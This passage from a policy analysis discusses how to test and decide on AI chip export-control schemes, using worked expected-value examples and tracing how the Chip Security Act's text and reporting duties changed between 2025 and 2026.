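Most of these problems make a scheme look better than it is. In a test, volunteers cooperate, caseloads are light, nobody has had time to adapt, and the technology is what the designers planned for. A scheme that fails under these conditions will rarely succeed under harder ones. For example, if chips in cooperating data centres can't respond reliably, officials can reject the device without studying smugglers. The main exception is a failure with an obvious, fixable cause, such as a software bug, which should be fixed before the scheme is tested again.

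Biased trials can also be better than the alternatives. Allcott found that applying trial results from other sites to a new site gave more accurate predictions than analysing the new site's own data without a randomised comparison. The bias was a reason to choose sites more carefully rather than abandon trials.

Results from several methods can support one another if the methods have different weaknesses. Suppose each of three tests would pass a bad scheme 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will pass it only 2.7% of the time. But suppose all three tests assume that barred companies can't rent chips elsewhere, and that this assumption causes two thirds of each test's errors. All three will then pass the bad scheme about 20% of the time.

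Agreement between the estimates of algorithmic progress has the same limitation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8-month estimate, from Epoch AI, concerns training compute. The 7½-month estimate, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), starts from the falling price of running models, which is at least a different kind of measurement. The 6-month estimate is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and would add much evidence only if he based it on his company's internal data rather than on published estimates.

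An evaluator should therefore list the assumptions behind each favourable result and check whether the results share any before counting them as separate evidence. The table shows the most that each method can contribute when done well.

| Method | Can refute the claim that | Can support | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | The rule covers the cases it is meant to cover | An estimate of the caseload if firms don't adapt | How firms respond |
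| Economic or game-theoretic model | The scheme works on its supporters' own assumptions | A judgment about which assumptions matter most | Whether those assumptions are true |
| Laboratory market | The trading rules are hard to rig | A choice between two sets of rules | What real permits would cost |
| Tabletop exercise | Someone has the information and authority to act | A list of likely weak points | How often each failure would happen |
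| Language models as players | The draft has no loopholes, once a lawyer confirms one | The script for an exercise with people | How often real people would do the same |
| Bench test | The device works when everyone cooperates | Its accuracy in the tested conditions | Deception, and what officials do with an alarm |
| Red team | An adversary with a stated budget can't defeat the device | A rough minimum cost for an attack | Stronger adversaries, and ways to avoid the device altogether |
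| Pilot | Firms and the agency can run the scheme on a small scale | Costs, response rates and detection of planted violations at similar sites | Market-wide prices, slow adaptation and rare disasters |
| Precedent from another field | Governments or firms would never accept such checks | The view that early versions can improve | Whether AI chips are similar enough |

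## Deciding whether to adopt on incomplete evidence

Officials usually have to decide on a scheme while some claims about it are still untested. They can reject it, test it further, adopt it in stages, adopt it with an expiry date, or adopt it now and revise it later. The choice depends mainly on how likely the scheme is to work, how much harm a failure would do, and how much they would lose by waiting. Nobody knows these quantities precisely, but officials can still use rough estimates to rule out some options.

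### What a test is worth

Suppose a scheme has a 60% chance of working. It brings a net benefit of 100 if it works and a net harm of 80 if it fails, in whatever unit officials use to compare the two. Adopting it now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 on average.

A perfect test would let officials adopt the scheme only if it works. Suppose the test takes a year, and a working scheme would have delivered 20 of its 100 units of benefit in that year. Testing first is worth 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 48, which is 20 more than adopting now. That gain is the value of the information minus the expected benefit lost by waiting.

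If a year's delay causes a loss of 60 instead, testing first is worth only 0.6 × 40 = 24, so adopting now, which is worth 28, is better. The two options are equal when the loss from delay, *d*, satisfies 0.6 × (100 − *d*) = 28, which gives a *d* of about 53.

An imperfect test is worth less than a perfect one. If a test passes 90% of the schemes that work and 20% of those that don't, and the loss from delay is 20, testing first is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 80 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 80, or about 37. The break-even loss from delay falls from 53 to 36. A weaker test that passes 80% of working schemes and 40% of failing ones is worth about 26, slightly less than adopting now.

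A test is worthless, even if it is free and instant, when no result would change the decision. With these payoffs, the scheme is worth adopting whenever its chance of working is above 80 / 180, or 44%. If a failed test would lower the chance only from 60% to 50%, officials would adopt the scheme whatever the result. Before they commission a test, they should therefore write down what they would do after each possible result.

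The 60% is a judgment, so it helps to repeat the calculation with other values. At 80%, the perfect test with a delay cost of 20 adds nothing, because adopting immediately and testing first are both worth 64. At 40%, officials who couldn't test the scheme would reject it, and the test is worth 32.

### Comparing the options

The same example can cover the other options with a few more assumptions. Suppose a year of binding use shows whether the scheme works, and a failing scheme has by then incurred 40 of its total cost of 80. If officials plan to revise the scheme, half of the failing schemes survive anyway because somebody benefits from them. If the scheme expires after one year, failing schemes always lapse, but a working one also has a 10% chance of lapsing. In the staged version, the scheme covers a quarter of the market in the first year.

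| Option | Value if a year's delay costs 20 | Value if a year's delay costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt now and never revise | 28 | 28 |
| Adopt now and revise after a year | 36 | 36 |
| Adopt with a one-year expiry date | 39 | 42 |
| Adopt in stages | 47 | 29 |
| Test for a year, perfect test | 48 | 24 |
| Test for a year, 90% and 20% test | 37 | 15 |

When delay does little harm, the best choice is to test the scheme and adopt it in stages. When delay does great harm, it is better to adopt the scheme at once and make it easy to end. In the first column, an expiry date is better than ordinary revision as long as the chance that a working scheme lapses is below one in six.

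The staged option probably looks better here than it should, because applying the rule to a quarter of the market may not reveal problems with prices or caseloads that appear only at full scale. Firms may also respond to a one-year expiry date by simply waiting for the rule to end, a weakness the table leaves out. A three-year term with a review after the first year would make waiting less attractive. The law should also specify what evidence lawmakers will get before they vote on renewal, such as the share of planted violations that inspectors found, so that they don't repeat the original argument with no new facts.

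The remote-access rule of November 2026 is an example of adopting first and revising later, since it took effect two months before comments close. Rejection makes sense when a cheap test has already refuted a link the scheme depends on. Rejecting a scheme leaves the existing rules in place, so its value of zero doesn't mean nothing is being done about the problem.

### The two steps of the Chip Security Act

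The U.S. Senate's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) combined several of these options in two main steps. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require location verification on advanced chips before export, using techniques already "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. Within a year, the Secretary would have to assess what further mechanisms to add.

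The second step requires much of what a good evaluation would measure. The assessment must cover each method's feasibility, reliability, effectiveness and cost, its effect on the chips' performance, and whether it would introduce new security weaknesses. It must also examine how easily someone could tamper with each method and estimate the cost of defeating it "at scale".

The office of Senator Cotton, the bill's Senate sponsor, says the second step has a longer timetable because companies need years to develop new generations of chips. The design is therefore a form of staged adoption in which each stage brings better devices rather than more firms.

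### How the text changed

Lawmakers have revised the bill several times. An August 2025 discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), had already moved the first deadline to one year and allowed audits as an alternative to signals. This early draft still contained the drafters' bracketed questions to one another. The table compares the original bill with a later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

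| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study before the first duty | None | Report to Congress within 210 days |
| First duty | Location verification within 180 days | A reliable check for diversion to countries of concern within one year, consistent with the report's recommendations |
| Ways to comply | Not listed | Site audits, company statements, location signals or other methods |
| Reports to Commerce | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The final rule may require a report when a check fails |
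| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| If that study favours them | Commerce must require them within two more years | Commerce may require them |

The 2026 text also drops the original bill's requirement that officials study how to verify what a chip is being used for and how to change the way an illicitly acquired chip functions. It bars any reading of the Act that would require kill switches or physical changes to chips. Its first study covers chips that someone has illegally "accessed", but the duty that follows mentions only diversion, so the Act could take full effect without addressing remote use.

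The change to reporting may matter most. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 version of the bill, in which the final rule "includes a reporting requirement" for checks that fail to confirm a chip's location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill that month by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Congressman Huizenga's office. By June, "includes" had become "may include". When chips disappear in transit, a missing reply is the only sign of a problem, and without a reporting requirement BIS might never learn that a reply was missing.

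Rehman, who has no legal background, also calculates that improved mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment. Under the original bill, they would have been compulsory within three years. Rehman assumes industry pressure caused the delays, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

The Act's prospects have improved. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's defence bill included the Act and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the congressional leaders to agree to keep the Act in the final bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

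The final text was not yet public at that point, so it may differ in detail from the June version. Eastland's sources say the negotiators made only minimal changes to the chip bills. Eastland describes the duty as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests companies will still have alternatives to location signals.

### Unproven, or good enough to start

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the mechanisms untested and warned that rushing to legislate complex, unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips. A 2025 letter from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and other trade associations asked lawmakers to have the industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluate the proposals jointly before making anything mandatory.

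Supporters think existing methods are good enough to start with. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points to working prototypes on H100 chips and to Nvidia's statement that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". It accuses the trade associations of creating a Catch-22 by opposing deployment and then citing the lack of it as evidence that the technology won't work.

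This is a fair reply to a demand for validation at global scale, which probably no device could satisfy before adoption, but a weaker one to a request for any independent test at all. Moving a few dozen chips that already run Nvidia's software across a border and back requires no new law, so the companies could have produced much of the evidence they say is missing.

The prototypes show that a chip can reply when its owner cooperates, but not that the same checks would expose a smuggler, which is what supporters need to show.

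The objection also applies more to the original bill than to the 2026 text, which would let a data centre without an outside network connection comply through site audits. Because of the phrase "feasible and appropriate", Commerce can't demand a technique that doesn't exist yet, so the dispute becomes who decides what is feasible.

That flexibility lets Commerce accept company statements instead of location signals, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes as the toughest of the three main options. If Commerce does so, the Act could be in force for years without anyone learning whether the signals work. As for the audits, Rehman notes that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or unannounced. A dishonest operator who knows the date has time to set out replicas.

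The original 180-day deadline left little room for testing. Transformer cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that rolling out location checks could take as little as six months, which is about the whole period. The 2026 timetable allows a little more time. Commerce would have 210 days to report, another 60 to propose regulations, and another 95 to issue the final rule. A year-long pilot would not fit, but a three-month trial near a border would if officials started planning it as soon as the Act passed.

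The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. In the invented example used earlier, location checks stopped 19% of diversion. At that rate, the Act would stop roughly 27,000 chips a year, and moving the deadline from 180 days to one year would let about 13,000 more through. If the extra time led to a rule that stopped 25% instead of 19%, the better rule would make up the loss in about 19 months.

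### What evidence could settle

Some of this dispute is about facts that a test could establish within a year. Engineers can measure how often compliant chips fail to respond, how often the location estimate puts a chip in the wrong country, whether the software slows the chips down, and how much it costs to deceive the system. Industry and the bill's supporters could agree on these tests now without agreeing on the bill.

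Foreign trust is harder to test. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would look like growing American control over the technology. A low error rate would not satisfy a foreign government that objects to the tracking itself. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. The June 2026 text is less reassuring, because it would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and user.

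Researchers could still test whether the objection affects sales by checking whether the foreign cloud providers that must now use Nvidia's tracking software start buying from other suppliers. They would have to allow for other causes, including the new export rules and the supply of Chinese chips. A company's requirement may also worry buyers less than a law would.

The remaining disagreement is about how much risk to accept, and the earlier example can show when a test would resolve it. Suppose a supporter and an opponent both think a scheme has a 60% chance of working and both value success at 100. The supporter puts the loss from failure at only 20, so would adopt the scheme if its chance of working were above 17%. The opponent fears losing foreign customers, puts the loss at 400, and wants a chance of at least 80%.

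| Test | Chance of working after a pass | Chance of working after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 80% of working schemes and 40% of failing ones | 75% | 33% |
| Passes 90% of working schemes and 20% of failing ones | 87% | 16% |

No result from the weaker test would change either person's mind, so paying for it would be a waste. The better test would lead both to adopt the scheme if it passed and reject it if it did not, even though they would still disagree about how large the loss would be if the scheme failed after adoption. But if the opponent put that loss at 1,000, they would want at least a 91% chance that the scheme would work, and even a pass on the better test would not give them that.

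Before testing a scheme, it is useful to ask each side what probability of success they would need to support it. An opponent who would still refuse at 99% is objecting to the scheme's purpose or side effects. More testing will only delay the argument with that opponent, or with a supporter who would adopt the scheme at 5%.

### Raising a requirement in steps

Staged adoption can also mean making a rule stricter over time, as in AI Futures Project's idea of a floor for safety research that starts at about 5% of a company's compute and rises to around 25%. Starting low limits the damage from a bad definition of safety research. If a company has a million chips and auditors wrongly accept a fifth of what it counts as safety research, a 5% floor lets it use 10,000 of those chips for other work. At 25%, the same error rate lets it use 50,000, and the company has more to gain from counting doubtful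 projects as safety research.

Each increase in the floor should therefore depend on a measured result. For example, two audit teams working separately might have to agree on at least 90% of a random sample of projects before the floor rises.

Someone also has to decide whether the floor rises when the evidence is unclear. If it rises only after a favourable report, companies that dislike it can block the increase by keeping poor records. If it rises automatically unless a published finding stops it, companies have a reason to help the auditors, but officials may be tempted to ignore problems. The automatic increase seems better if an independent body has the power to publish the finding.

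A slow increase also gives up much of the benefit. If the floor rises by five percentage points every six months, it takes two years to reach 25% and averages 12.5% over that time. At the fivefold yearly growth mentioned earlier, the compute used to train frontier models would grow 25-fold over the same two years. A regulator who expects the greatest danger within two years should take larger steps and accept a higher risk of mistakes.

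### Building capacity first

Another view is that governments should build the ability to enforce rules before they impose strict ones. That means hiring investigators and engineers, compiling a register of chips and learning what normal use looks like. When nobody enforces a strict rule, honest firms bear most of the burden and other firms learn that they can ignore it. Trained staff and a good register would also remain useful if officials chose a different scheme.

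The drawback is again the delay. Suppose a year of preparation costs 5 and raises the scheme's chance of working from 60% to 75%. If a year's delay reduces the benefit of a working scheme by 20, to 80, preparing first is worth 0.75 × 80 − 0.25 × 80 − 5 = 35, compared with 28 for adopting now. If the delay reduces the benefit by 60, preparing first is worth only 5, and it would be better to start with a light duty, such as reporting, and build capacity while it is in force.

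Legislators may also be reluctant to fund an office for a rule that doesn't exist yet, and firms have little reason to answer questions from an agency without legal powers. Baker suggests starting AI treaties with an incomplete system that officials can quickly extend, which avoids part of this problem.

The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act requires studies before the first duty begins, and it lets Commerce require mechanisms that "vary by geographical region and by party". Officials could use that power to begin in a few places and compare the results, although they would be expected to choose according to risk rather than by lottery.

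However, the amendment itself provides no money for investigators, and keeping a register of exported chips is optional. Rehman argues that the register should be compulsory, partly because its records could help verify a future treaty. Even without a treaty, there is a strong case for starting the register immediately, because inspections and location checks also depend on it.

### A checklist for a test report

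Someone who has to decide on a scheme will usually see a report on a test rather than the test itself. Four groups of questions will expose most weak reports:

1. **Who ran it?** Find out who paid for the test, who chose the sites or testers, and who could have stopped publication. If the seller or the agency did any of these, look for a part of the result that an outsider has checked.
2. **What did they fix in advance?** The report should give the claim, the comparison, the adversary's budget and the pass mark, with proof of the date on which the evaluator fixed them. If the pass mark is missing, ask what result the evaluator would have called a failure.
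3. **What did they leave out?** Count the sites that refused, the trials that the evaluator discarded and the attacks that the rules of the test prohibited. Then check which links in the chain of claims the test did not reach.
4. **What result would have stopped adoption?** If officials can't name one, the test did not inform their decision, however well the evaluator ran it.

The first study in the June 2026 text does poorly on this checklist. Commerce would run the study, then write and enforce the rule. The text requires extensive consultation with chip companies and outside experts, but no independent test.

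The text sets some criteria in advance, requiring the recommended mechanisms to detect smuggling effectively, be feasible and cost-effective, and protect American technological leadership. It gives no numerical threshold for any of these, so almost any device could meet them on a generous reading.

The most important omission is resistance to attack. Only the later study, due up to two years after enactment, must include an estimate of the cost of defeating the mechanisms. By then the first duty could have been in force for a year.

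The text also doesn't specify what result would stop adoption. The first report has to identify the mechanisms that Commerce "plans to propose", which assumes that it will propose some. Commerce can waive the requirements on grounds concerning competition from foreign chips and national security, but not because of a high error rate. Commerce could fill this gap by announcing, before it tests anything, the error rate above which it would rely on inspections instead.
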